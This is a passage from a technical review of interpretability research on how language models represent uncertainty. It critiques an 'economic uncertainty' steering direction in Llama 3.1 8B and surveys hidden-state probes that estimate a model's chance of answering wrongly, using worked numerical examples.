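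Results from a different model hint that periods carry this sort of summary. In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break Gemma-2-9B's activations on Reuters news into features, and predicted share returns from them. In the February version of the paper, a trading strategy based on the 762 features grouped under punctuation and symbols had a Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its variability) of 4.65, compared with 5.51 for all 5,000 features. Removing the punctuation features from the full set barely lowered the Sharpe ratio. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model stores a sentence's meaning in the punctuation mark that ends it. However, the support for this is loose because many of the labels in that group describe computer code.

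A problem with the patching result is that the question comes before the statement. By the time the model reaches the period, it has already read that it must choose between HIGH and LOW, and has seen examples of both. The vector at the period could therefore contain a provisional answer of HIGH or LOW instead of a description of the firm's prospects. One could test this by running the same statements without the question in front and checking whether the same direction appears. Wang and colleagues extracted the direction only inside the labeling prompt, so it's unclear whether a model reading a transcript for another purpose would have a comparable signal at the period.

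For each set of statements, they computed a direction as the difference of means over the 100 training pairs, at layer 12 and the final period, and scaled it to length 1. The templated statements give the direction d_T, and the natural ones, which Wang and colleagues call "synthetic", give d_S. The cosine between the two directions is 0.50, or an angle of 60 degrees.

How much is 0.50? Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers per activation, and two random directions in that many dimensions usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero. The overlap is therefore far from accidental. On the other hand,

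d_T = 0.50 · d_S + 0.87 · r

where r is a direction of length 1 at right angles to d_S. So the larger part of d_T has nothing to do with d_S. Wang and colleagues call the overlap moderate, which is fair, but their abstract says that models represent economic uncertainty "with a single direction". A shared component, plus another component for each style of writing, would fit the figure just as well.

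### An index that ranks but has no zero

To measure uncertainty with a direction, Wang and colleagues projected the test statements onto it and predicted HIGH if the result was positive and LOW if it was negative. They also tried a classifier that uses the class centers and the covariance of the activations. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Training set | Test set | Projection, cut at 0 | HIGH only | LOW only | Centers and covariance |
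|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templated | Templated | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Natural | Natural | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Natural | Templated | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Templated | Natural | 67 | 100 | 34 | 95.5 |

With the template-derived direction (last row), 66 of the 100 natural LOW statements had a positive projection, so the rule classified them as uncertain. It never made the opposite error. These one-sided errors suggest that the readings for natural statements are all shifted upwards.

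Some invented projections show how this can happen:

| Set | LOW statements | HIGH statements |
|---|---|---|
| Templated | −5, −4, −3 | 3, 4, 5 |
| Natural | −1, 1, 2 | 5, 6, 8 |

In the templated set, zero happens to lie halfway between the classes. In the natural set, a cutoff of zero classifies all three HIGH statements correctly but only one of the three LOW ones, or four out of six (67%). The index still ranks every HIGH statement above every LOW one, so the AUROC is 1, and a cutoff of 3.5 would classify all six correctly. The two errors come from assuming that zero separates the classes in both sets.

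A shift like this is expected because a projection adds up everything in the activation that has a component along d. That can include sentence length, jargon, or earlier text in the prompt. In the patching experiment, Wang and colleagues put two worked examples before each templated statement and four before each natural one, so the context also differed. If natural statements score 3 points higher for reasons unrelated to uncertainty, a reading of 1 is high for a templated statement but low for a natural one.

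Labeling some texts of each new kind by hand and using them to set the cutoff is safer than subtracting each genre's average. Subtraction would make the readings comparable within bank statements and within mining reports, but it won't suit every purpose because it would also erase any real difference between banks and mining companies.

The 67% accuracy doesn't by itself show that the projections rank the statements well. Suppose the natural LOW statements had projections of −1, 3 and 6, and the HIGH ones 2, 5 and 7. A cut at zero would again classify four of the six correctly, but only six of the nine possible HIGH–LOW pairs would be in the right order, for an AUROC of 0.67, and no cut would classify all six statements correctly. Wang and colleagues don't report an AUROC for the projections. Their argument that the cut at zero caused the errors rests on the second classifier, which correctly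 classified 98% of the HIGH statements and 93% of the LOW ones.

That classifier takes the average activation of each class in the templated training set, μ_high and μ_low, and assigns a new activation h to the nearer one. It measures distance as

D²(h, μ) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the entries of an activation vary within a class and how they vary together. Differences along noisy entries count for less. Comparing the two distances amounts to checking the sign of

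(μ_high − μ_low)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − m)

with m the midpoint between the centers. This rule differs from the simple projection in two ways. It moves the cut from zero to the midpoint, and it replaces the direction μ_high − μ_low with a different one, Σ⁻¹(μ_high − μ_low).

The new direction alone can correct a classification. In an example where activations have two entries, the class centers are (−2, −1) for LOW and (2, 1) for HIGH. The midpoint is (0, 0), so the cut stays at 0. The first rule uses the difference of means, (4, 2). If the entries vary independently within each class, with variances of 1 and 4, the second rule uses (4, 0.5). For a natural LOW statement with activation (−1, 4), the first rule gives −4 + 8 = 4, which wrongly classifies it as HIGH, while the second gives −4 + 2 = −2, which is correctly LOW.

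The 95.5% result shows that layer 12 contains enough information for a classifier trained only on templated statements to sort natural ones. This is a substantial result, probably the best in the paper. It doesn't show that the projection onto d_T ranks natural statements well, though that remains plausible. Keeping d_T and moving only the cutoff would have settled this.

The direction from natural statements separated the templated statements perfectly, and Wang and colleagues say that it generalizes better than the direction from templated statements. The perfect result may be weak evidence for this, because the templated statements are so extreme that many directions might separate an "immutable schedule" from "deep unpredictability".

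Every statement in these tests is either HIGH or LOW, so a direction can also score 100% without distinguishing slight uncertainty from great uncertainty. A graded test would vary only the range of a forecast, such as a drop in sales of 17%–18%, 15%–20% or 5%–30%. Computed as before, the standard deviations are 0.3, 1.4 and 7.2 percentage points. Projections of −4, −3 and 5 would roughly follow these values. If the projections were instead −4, 5 and 5.2, the direction would mostly detect whether there is uncertainty, not how much, and an economist couldn't use it to compare two firms that both face some uncertainty.

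### Turning LOW into HIGH

Wang and colleagues next added the direction to the residual stream at the last position of the prompt, at strengths from −10 to 10, and looked at which word came next. With the template-derived direction and the natural statements, the labels stayed correct at strengths from −2 to 2. Beyond that range, more labels flipped as the strength increased, until the model called every statement HIGH at 7 and LOW at −7. In the other combinations of direction and test set, the model gave every statement the same label at a strength of about 6 or 6.5.

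This same direction misclassified two-thirds of the natural LOW statements. A direction can evidently work well for changing what a model writes even if it measures uncertainty poorly, at least with the cut at zero.

Wang and colleagues see the flips as strong causal evidence for a universal representation of uncertainty. By the standard of Joshi and colleagues, steering identifies only a "control handle", and the claim that the model *represents* a concept this way needs further evidence, such as transfer to other kinds of text and effects confined to the concept. The experiment shows some transfer, since a direction from stilted templates changed the labels of much more natural statements, but it doesn't test whether the effects are confined to uncertainty.

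The location of the edit also makes the result harder to interpret. The edit is applied at the position where the next word has to be HIGH or LOW, and the patching experiment found that from the middle layers on, this position already holds nearly everything needed for the answer. A direction that merely favored the word HIGH over LOW would produce the same curves. It would also explain why the model never produced any other word when steered with the template-derived direction, which Wang and colleagues count as a sign of robustness.

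*Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry* (2026) gives this worry some support. It built directions for concepts such as "desert" from a model's yes/no labels, then steered the model with them while asking the same kind of question about unrelated things such as pianos. The answers flipped from no to yes for 11 or 12 of 12 objects. When the model wrote freely on neutral topics, the same kind of steering produced at most two extra mentions of the concept across 12 prompts. The paper attributes this gap to the measure, since keyword counts register an edit only if it carries through 128 tokens of text, but steering still changed nearly all the labels with little effect on the prose.

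Asking the model whether *predictability*, rather than uncertainty, is HIGH or LOW would distinguish between the two explanations of the earnings-call result. Adding the direction should then produce LOW if it represents uncertainty, but still produce HIGH if it represents the word HIGH.

Wang and colleagues report no control directions either. The most basic control is a random vector of the same length. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared steering directions with such vectors at 109 settings and found that the intended behaviour increased by an average of 0.124 with the real directions and 0.001 with the random ones. Directions computed after shuffling the labels also had almost no effect. A random vector would probably have had little effect in Wang and colleagues' experiment too, since simply damaging the activations would be unlikely to push every label one way when the vector was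 added and the other way when it was subtracted.

A direction for sentiment would be a more demanding control. One would compute it from good and bad news of equal certainty, then check how much it overlaps with the earnings-call direction and whether it also flips the labels. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), which steered Gemma-2-9B towards using analogies, similarly tested whether its direction merely made the text plainer. On creative-writing prompts that didn't call for analogies, the steered texts became longer and contained more analogies, which is evidence against that explanation.

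The strength of 7 is also hard to interpret, because Wang and colleagues give only the raw number and a reader can't tell whether it is small or large relative to the activation's length. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) expresses strength as a fraction of that length, because the length grows with the size of the model.

### Less money in shares

The last experiment is the best evidence that the direction does more than favor a word, because the model isn't asked to answer HIGH or LOW. Wang and colleagues collected 40 excerpts from real earnings calls, labeled HIGH or LOW, and asked Llama 3.1 8B to act as a financial analyst with $1,000 to split between US Treasuries and the company's shares. Every prompt gave the company's sector, size, recent return and volatility, and how strongly its shares move with the market. Some prompts also included the excerpt, and the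 model answered each prompt ten times.

Without steering, and after adjusting for the company's figures and sector, the model put 14.0 percentage points less into shares after a high-uncertainty statement than after a low-uncertainty one. Compared with no statement, a high-uncertainty statement lowered the allocation to shares by 5.5 points. This implies that a low-uncertainty statement raised it by roughly 8.5 points, so more than half of the gap seems to come from reassurance.

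Some of that reassurance may come from good news in the excerpts. In one LOW excerpt, the defense company Northrop Grumman exceeds the top of its sales guidance, although in another Starbucks reports a sharp fall in its profit margin. The printed HIGH and LOW excerpts come from different companies. Using the answers without a statement as a baseline should remove most fixed differences between the companies, but it can't remove a difference in tone between the excerpts.

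For the steering test, Wang and colleagues kept the text the same and added the direction at layer 12 to every token position, at strengths from −5 to 5. For both kinds of statement, adding the direction generally reduced the amount the model put into shares, and subtracting it increased the amount. At strength 1, however, the model put more into shares. Beyond strength 4 in either direction, it often ignored the instructions and allocated more than $1,000. Wang and colleagues suspect noise and recommend choosing the strength carefully. These results leave strengths 2 to 4 for making the model more cautious.

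It is also unclear which direction the experiment used. The text gives the one from the natural statements, but the figure caption gives the one from the templates. The two directions have a cosine of 0.50, so moving 4 units along one changes the reading on the other by only 2. The result would be more impressive if the caption is correct, because a direction learned from sentences about "immutable" schedules would have changed decisions about real companies.

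Wang and colleagues point out that the result agrees with economic theory, in which uncertainty discourages risky investment. But other changes would also reduce the amount in shares. In a standard textbook model, an investor who weighs average return against variance puts the following fraction into the risky asset:

w = μ / (γσ²)

Here μ is the expected return above that of the safe asset, σ² is the variance and γ is the investor's risk aversion. With μ = 0.04, σ² = 0.04 and γ = 2, the investor puts 50% into shares. Doubling σ², doubling γ or halving μ would each lower this to 25%. Steering could have increased the model's uncertainty about the company's future, increased its risk aversion, or lowered its forecast of the company's results. Asking the model for a sales forecast with a range would help to distinguish these, since more uncertainty should widen the range without moving its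 middle.

### Steering risk aversion through features

Chen and colleagues ran a similar allocation test with features that already had labels, and their results show that a move out of shares is not specific to one feature. In the February version, Gemma-2-9B split $100 between bonds and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, 100 times at each steering level. The table gives the average percentage in shares for two of the features.

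| Steering level | "Financial risk" | "Financial performance" |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 47.50 | 27.20 |
| −50 | 39.40 | 29.90 |
| 0 | 38.45 | 38.45 |
| 50 | 30.80 | 46.40 |
| 100 | 29.55 | 54.95 |

Suppressing "financial performance" moved more money out of shares than amplifying "financial risk" did. An experimenter who saw only the allocations couldn't tell which feature had changed. Tatsat and Shater (2025) found a related overlap in *Beyond the Black Box*, where steering a "credit risk" feature in a smaller Gemma model changed how the model rated the sentiment of financial news.

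Another version of the paper replaces the ready-made labels with a procedure designed for finance. Chen and colleagues chose 46 economic topics, had a GPT model write short phrases about each, and recorded which of the autoencoder's 131,072 features responded. They kept 7,278 that were active and fairly specific to one topic. As a check, they amplified a topic's features and asked for three financial concepts. Amplifying the derivatives features, for example, produced words like "option" and "call".

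Risk aversion is one of the topics, but uncertainty isn't. The paper's forecasting prompt does allow the answer "uncertain", alongside "increase" and "decrease", but its analysis of which features matter uses only

ℓ = log(p_increase / p_decrease)

ℓ is 0 for an article that gets 45% for each direction and 10% for "uncertain", and also for one that gets 5% for each direction and 90% for "uncertain". The method explains why a forecast points up or down but does not measure how uncertain the forecast is.

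Chen and colleagues also compared steering with telling the model to be, for example, 50% more risk-averse. Steering changed the probability of the safe choice gradually, whereas the instructions made it jump. The jumps remained when they varied the instruction in steps between −10% and 10%, and also appeared in GPT-5.5, a much larger model.

Part of the smoothness comes from how they set the strength. They chose a target probability π for the safe option and computed

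α = (logit(π) − L₀) / g

where logit(π) = log(π / (1 − π)), L₀ is the log-odds of the safe option before steering, and g is how fast the log-odds change with α at the start. Suppose the safe option begins at 40%. A strength of "50%" targets the point halfway from there to certainty, which is 70%. The log-odds must rise from −0.41 to 0.85, and if g is 0.02, α comes to about 63. Equal steps on this scale aim at equal steps in probability, while the instructions had no such calibration. The comparison therefore favors steering from the outset. It is still useful to know that the approximation held up well enough to give a gradual response, and that strengths calibrated on one prompt had nearly the same effect on two rewordings of it.

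The instructions also changed the activity of features for other economic topics. Chen and colleagues present this as a drawback of prompting, but they measured the spillover only for prompts, so we don't know whether steering causes less. They acknowledge that the raw steering coefficient has "no common scale across applications". It therefore has much the same defect as the number Wang and colleagues read off, since a coefficient of 50 means little until someone has calibrated it for the task.

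Chen and colleagues could calibrate a model's optimism against trading returns. Without steering, Gemma-2-9B classified 64.5% of news items as good for the company's shares. Steering a positivity feature moved this figure from 56.0% at a strength of −100 to 77.2% at 100. When they traded on the classifications in historical data, the Sharpe ratio was 3.87 for the unsteered model and rose to as much as 4.28 when the model was made less positive, which suggests that it had been too optimistic. An uncertainty direction could be tested in a similar way against the volatility of a company's shares in the months after an earnings call, which is a rough measure of how uncertain its prospects were.

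## Estimating a model's own uncertainty from its hidden states

The direction that Wang and colleagues found concerns a company's prospects. Researchers use the same tools to estimate how likely a model's own answer is to be wrong. These estimates are much easier to check because trivia questions, for example, have an answer key, while nobody can look up how uncertain a firm's sales forecast really was.

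To get a number from a hidden state, researchers have to decide what the number should match. Some train a probe to predict whether the model's answers are right, and others train one to predict how much its sampled answers differ in meaning. Researchers can also build a direction from words of doubt and certainty, without labeling any answers.

### Probes trained on right and wrong answers

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained a model with 52 billion parameters to predict P(IK), the "probability that I know" the answer to a question. The model first answered each question 30 times with random sampling. If 20 of the answers were right, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know", so the best prediction for it was 2/3. A small output head added to the model computed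 P(IK) from the hidden state at the last token of the question.

The training changed the whole model along with the added output. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) left the model unchanged and trained only a linear probe on its last layer. They sampled 32 answers per question. If the model got 47% of them right, the probe should output 0.47.

P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864 on new questions from TriviaQA. It also changed with the information in the prompt. P(IK) was 18% for a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question.

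P(IK) could simply reflect how hard a question is for any language model. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by comparing two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different texts, using questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it got right and 0.408 on those only model B got right. Model B's averages were 0.477 on the questions only it got right and 0.409 on those only model A got right. P(IK) therefore depends partly on the particular model, but the difference is only about six percentage points. Most of its accuracy probably comes from separating hard questions from easy ones.

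A high P(IK) doesn't always mean that the model has settled on one answer. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, a model is asked for a composite number between 1 and 100. If it picks numbers in that range at random, it will be right about three times in four, even though its answers vary widely.

### Probes trained on semantic entropy

In that example semantic entropy would be high, because the answers differ in meaning. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained probes to predict it. Suppose a model names the capital of Australia ten times and gives Canberra six times, Sydney three times and Melbourne once. The semantic entropy is

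−(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 1.30 bits

Kossen and colleagues computed semantic entropy from ten samples per question and split the questions into a high and a low group, at the threshold that minimized variation within the groups. They then trained a linear probe to predict a question's group from a single hidden state, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. Once trained, the probe works without the ten samples and so avoids most of the added computation, since sampling multiplies the computation per question by 5 to 10.

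The drawback of splitting questions into two groups is that the output, like that of Hartley's newspaper classifier, is the probability of belonging to a group, not an amount of uncertainty. A question that is only slightly above the threshold, but clearly so, can score as high as one with ten different answers.

On four question-answering datasets, probes trained to predict semantic entropy generally worked better on new datasets than probes trained on correctness, but not as well as sampling ten answers. Kossen and colleagues suggest that semantic entropy is easier to read from a hidden state because it is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on the outside world. The same reasoning implies that the probe will tend to miss errors the model repeats every time.

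### Before and after the answer

A probe can use the hidden state at the end of the question or at the end of the answer. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared the two on five open models of up to 32 billion parameters and nine datasets. Kale also tested a compromise called distillation. An after-answer probe learns from right and wrong answers and gives each training example a probability t. A second probe, which gets only the before-answer state, then learns to match t by minimising

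Σ (ĉ − t)²

where ĉ is its own estimate. A lucky guess has the label 1, but its t may be only 0.6, so t can be a more informative target than the label. The average AUROCs were as follows:

| Domain | Before the answer | Before, distilled | After the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

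Estimates improve in every domain when the probe reads the hidden state after the answer instead of before it, but not by much. In mathematics, even a probe that uses the state after the full solution ranks only two out of three pairs correctly. Calibration also improves, with expected calibration error on factual recall falling from 0.161 before the answer to 0.133 with distillation and 0.104 after the answer. An after-answer estimate takes 2.2 to 2.5 times as much computation, mostly because the model has to write the answer first. The extra computation matters when the estimate is used to decide whether to use this model at all, but not when the user needs the answer anyway.

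By the averages in the table, distillation closes more than half of the gap in each domain. Kale reports that it closes only 32% of the gap in mathematics, perhaps because that figure was averaged differently. Kale also reports that distilled probes trained on 25 examples beat ordinary before-answer probes trained on 25. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the after-answer probe that supplies the targets was trained on about a thousand labeled answers.

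### How much of the signal is in the question

At the end of the question, the hidden state can only reflect the question and what the model has computed from it. A classifier that sees only the question's text might predict the model's success just as well as one that reads the hidden state, by learning which kinds of question are hard. In *HARISSA* (2026), a small text classifier predicted a model's success on BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles, with an AUROC of 0.74. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, its AUROC was only 0.53. Success on a medical question seems to depend on whether the model has learned the particular fact, which can't be determined from the wording.

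In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used a bag-of-words baseline, a linear model that predicted from the weighted word counts of a mathematics question whether the majority of five answers would be right. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this baseline reached an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.80 for a probe on the hidden state. When the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B gave a single answer, question length alone (0.73) beat the linear probe (0.68). The choice of baseline therefore matters a good deal. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicts whether a program will pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881, against 0.657 for prompt length, but word counts would have been a harder baseline to beat.

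Lugoloobi and colleagues also used problems from a school mathematics competition, with difficulty ratings based on students' results. The hidden states predicted how hard students found a problem (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) much better than how often the model itself would solve it (0.40 to 0.64). Long reasoning made the model's success even harder to predict. As the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B went from low to high, its accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A nonlinear probe raised the AUROC at high effort to 0.76, but it did worse than the linear probe on the competition problems.

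*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that a before-answer direction contains more than question difficulty. The direction was the difference between a model's mean hidden states on TriviaQA questions it went on to answer correctly and on those it got wrong. On TriviaQA, a classifier that used only the question text beat this direction for five of the six models, but the direction did better than the classifier on new factual topics. When the task was to name the country a city is in, the direction's AUROC was 0.73 to 0.88, compared with 0.66 to 0.71 for the classifier.

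The direction nearly fails on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, where its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.60. It may also partly reflect how famous the subject of a question is. On questions about birth years, one model's highest-scoring correct answers were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, but its answer for A. A. Milne also scored high and was ten years too late. Directions from the smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to each other, so there may be no single direction for correctness.

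Comparing several answers to the same question removes the effect of question difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) predicts whether an answer will be correct from hidden states 48 tokens into the reasoning, before the model has stated an answer. The AUROC was 0.758, although only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong. Surface features of the text did about as well across questions, but the hidden states still helped distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one to the same question.

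### From a score to a probability

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use the score

(h − m)·w / ‖w‖

where w is the difference of means and m the midpoint between the two class averages. Like any raw projection, it isn't a probability. To find out how often answers with a given score are right, one has to collect labeled answers and count.

Here is an invented example with 400 answers from each of two tasks, where a higher score means more uncertainty:

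| Score | Answers per task | Wrong on task A | Wrong on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 100 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 100 | 15 | 35 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 100 | 30 | 55 |
| Above 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 80 |

On task A, an answer with a score of 0.5 has a 30% chance of being wrong. One could also fit a smooth curve, p = σ(a·score + b), which has only two parameters and so needs fewer labels. Either way, the order of the answers stays the same, apart from ties within a row, so the mapping turns the score into a chance of error without making it better at finding errors.

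On task B, the same table would give a risk of 30% when the true risk is 55%. The gaps in the four rows are 15, 20, 25 and 20 points, which gives an expected calibration error of 0.20. The ranking is still nearly as good, with an AUROC of 0.75 on task B compared with 0.78 on task A when the scores are grouped as in the table. The probabilities are badly off because task B is harder, and a new count on task B would correct them.

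Such a count requires a small set of labeled answers. With 30 errors among 100 answers, the estimated error rate has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. No mapping can fix a score that ranks answers almost at random, as the TriviaQA direction did on GSM8K for some models.

Real probes behave in much the same way. P(IK) was very well calibrated on TriviaQA, the dataset it was trained on, but mostly too low on others. On LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word of a passage, it was low for nearly every question. On GSM8K, it was mostly too low after training on TriviaQA alone, but too high after training on three more tasks. Estimates can also be miscalibrated if the share of right answers in the sample differs from the share in actual use. Kale selected questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of a sample. If a model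 gets 90% of its users' questions right, a mapping fitted to such a sample will underestimate its reliability.

In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) deliberately trained probes on questions much easier than some of those they tested them on. Their models answered more than 90% of the 1,000 training questions correctly. For Llama-3.1-8B, the after-answer probe had a calibration error of 0.054 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that the model mostly gets right. On GPQA, which experts wrote to be difficult, the model got only 25% right and the same probe's calibration error was 0.551. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.824 to 0.685.

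Hager and colleagues wanted a way to train the probe without hard questions that have known answers. They damaged the model so that it made mistakes even on easy questions, for example by *dropout*, which sets random activations to zero. They trained the probe on the damaged model's hidden states and errors, then used it on the intact model. With dropout, the calibration error on GPQA fell from 0.551 to 0.179, but AUROC also fell, from 0.685 to 0.624.

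The tests covered three models on two hard datasets, with probes before and after the answer, for a total of 12 settings. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Dropout improved it in 11 settings, but AUROC fell in 6. Dropout seems mainly to have made the probes less confident. This worsened calibration on easy questions, and for Phi-4 on ARC-Easy, the after-answer probe's calibration error rose from 0.008 to 0.181.

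The improved scores are still poor. If a model gets a fraction a of the answers right, giving every answer the probability a yields a Brier score of a(1 − a). For Llama on GPQA this is 0.247 × 0.753 = 0.186, which is better than the dropout probe's 0.227. A probe trained on artificial uncertainty beat such a constant in only 2 of the 12 settings. However, finding the right constant requires labeled hard questions, and Hager and colleagues assume there are none.

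### Building directions from words of doubt

*U-Space* avoids the need for labeled answers by starting from the dictionary. Braun, Loose and colleagues took 61 words of doubt and 348 words of certainty from published lists and removed those that the model splits into several tokens. A separate language model sorted the words into four categories by comparing them with a one-line definition of each. Some examples:

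| Category | Doubt | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | ambiguous, unclear | invariable, doubtless |
| Incompleteness | unknown, unexplained | guaranteeing, complete |
| Conflicting evidence | contradictory, inconclusive | conclusive, unambiguously |
| General uncertainty | doubtful, unreliable | emphatic, decisively |

Each word has a row in the unembedding matrix, which determines the word's score at the last layer. To use the words at a middle layer, one has to know how changes there affect the last layer. Braun and colleagues estimate this with an averaged Jacobian, a method from Gurnee and colleagues' work on global workspaces. A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes. Here it records how much each entry of the final state changes when an entry of the middle state rises slightly:

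J̄ = average of ∂h_L,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average runs over ordinary texts and over all pairs of a position t and a later or equal position t′. About 100 unlabeled texts are enough. The direction for word a at the middle layer is then

g_a = (W_U diag(γ) J̄)ᵀ e_a

where W_U is the unembedding matrix, γ rescales the final state's entries and e_a picks out the word's row. Moving the middle state along g_a makes the model more likely to write the word, on average and for small moves.

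Suppose states have two entries, γ changes nothing, and the row for "unclear" is (1, 1). Raising the first entry of the middle state by 1 changes the final state by (2, 1), and raising the second changes it by (0, 1). The score for "unclear" goes up by 3 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the word's direction at the middle layer is (3, 1).

For each category, Braun and colleagues average the directions of the doubt words, average those of the certainty words, and subtract, after scaling each average to length 1. This removes what the two groups of words have in common. They then adjust the four resulting directions until all are at right angles, using

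U = B(BᵀB)^(−1/2)

where B holds the four directions as columns. The adjustment treats the categories alike and doesn't favor one as the starting point. The four columns of U span the U-Space.

To check that the model represents these categories internally, Braun and colleagues wrote pairs of short prompts that contain no words expressing doubt. In one pair, both prompts describe two vans that hold different numbers of crates, but one says that "it" was loaded to three-quarters of capacity and the other specifies the morning van. They averaged the differences in Qwen3.5's hidden states over twelve such pairs and compared the result with the direction of every token in the vocabulary. Of the 248,320 tokens, "ambiguous" was the second closest and "ambiguity" the fifth. The categories overlap, however, since the directions found this way for ambiguity, incompleteness and conflicting evidence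 have cosines between 0.51 and 0.65 with one another.

### Turning four projections into one score

The readout starts by scaling the hidden state to length 1 and projecting it onto the four directions, which gives four numbers, α₁ to α₄. The remaining steps are

s_c = log(1 + exp(2α_c / ‖α‖))

A = √(s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄²)

Braun and colleagues call A the alignment with the positive cone, which is the set of all mixtures of the four directions with no negative weights. Because every s_c is positive, a strong sign of certainty in one category can't cancel a sign of doubt in another.

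If all four projections are 0.03, then ‖α‖ is 0.06, each s_c is log(1 + e) = 1.31, and A is 2.63. If all four are −0.03, A is 0.63. These are the highest and lowest possible values of A. Four projections of 0.003 also give 2.63, because the formula divides by ‖α‖. A therefore depends on the direction of the state within the U-Space, but not on its length there.

The final score multiplies A, taken at the marker that ends the model's reasoning, by the mean predictive entropy H̄ over all the reasoning tokens:

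S = A · H̄

With a mean entropy of 0.4, the two examples get 1.05 and 0.25. H̄ is meant to measure how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are, while A is meant to measure a kind of uncertainty that the model could express in words. Braun and colleagues fixed the layer in advance at two-thirds of the model's depth, rather than tuning it to the benchmarks.

The directions come from words that can describe either a situation or a model's doubt about its answer, and the token-level readings seem to pick up both. When Qwen3.5 wrote that Shakespeare never specifies whether Hamlet was left-handed, the tokens scored highest on incompleteness. The model may have been quite sure of that statement, since the information is missing from the play itself. Connecting the score with the model's own uncertainty requires testing it against right and wrong answers.

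Braun and colleagues ran this test on three models that reason before they answer: Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.5-27B and Magistral-Small. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, Omni-MATH, SuperGPQA and TriviaQA. The average AUROC of S was 71.1%, compared with 67.3% for mean entropy alone and 50% for guessing.

### Longer answers are more often wrong

Counting the generated tokens gives an AUROC of 68.6, which is higher than mean entropy's and only 2.5 points below that of S. Models tend to write more when a question is hard for them. On the four benchmarks, the median wrong answer was between 1.3 and 4.8 times as long as the median right one. Any score that rises with length will therefore look like a measure of uncertainty.

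To separate the two, Braun and colleagues sorted the answers into ten groups by length, computed AUROC within each group and averaged the results. Suppose 10 of 100 short answers and 50 of 100 long answers are wrong. A score of 1 for long answers and 0 for short ones has an AUROC of 0.74 overall, but 0.5 within each group, because all the answers in a group have the same score.

Among answers of similar length, the token count's score fell to 52.4, about as expected. It probably stayed above 50 because lengths still vary a little within each group. S fell only to 69.2. S also scored best in all nine comparisons, which cover three models and three measures (AUROC and two others that focus on how well a score picks out the errors).

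An answer's length is useful for deciding which answers to double-check, and it takes almost no effort to measure. But anyone claiming that a hidden state contains a measure of uncertainty has to rule out length as an alternative explanation. Comparing only answers of similar length can help, but if uncertainty makes a model reason for longer, this also removes some of the real signal.

Braun and colleagues therefore changed the length directly. They gave Gemma 4 easy questions such as "What color is snow?" and filled the space for reasoning with up to 20,000 tokens of counting ("1, 2, 3" and so on), keeping the answer the same. Scores summed over tokens kept rising as the count got longer. Averages such as mean entropy fell towards the low value for counting, which is very predictable. A changed a little and then leveled off. This is good evidence that A doesn't just track length, but it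 doesn't show the same for S, which also includes mean entropy and so should fall with it.

The score S seems to capture something that counting words of doubt in the model's reasoning misses. Among answers of similar length, counting the different doubt words gave AUROCs of only 52 to 59. In 77% of Gemma's answers the reasoning contained no doubt words, and S did just as well on those (68.6) as on the full set (68.4).

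### Accuracy and cost

The table compares the average AUROC, in percent, of several methods on the same three models and four benchmarks. TokUR adds small random changes to the model's weights and measures how much the predictions vary.

| Score | What it takes | All answers | Similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | one answer | 68.6 | 52.4 |
| Mean entropy | one answer | 67.3 | 65.9 |
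| A alone | one answer | 71.0 | 66.9 |
| S = A · H̄ | one answer | 71.1 | 69.2 |
| TokUR | five extra passes | 69.6 | 60.2 |
| Semantic entropy | ten sampled answers | 67.8 | 66.0 |
| Linear probe, same benchmark | 512 labeled answers | 78.5 | 74.9 |
| Linear probe, new benchmark | 512 labeled answers | 64.1 | 61.4 |
| Difference of means, new benchmark | 512 labeled answers | 70.1 | 64.3 |

S improves on simple entropy by a modest 3.8 points on all answers and 3.4 points on answers of similar length. At similar lengths, the gain is about two points for Gemma and Qwen and nearly six for Magistral. On all of Magistral's answers, S (65.7) does worse than both the number of tokens (67.8) and A alone (68.5), because the weak entropy signal lowers its score.

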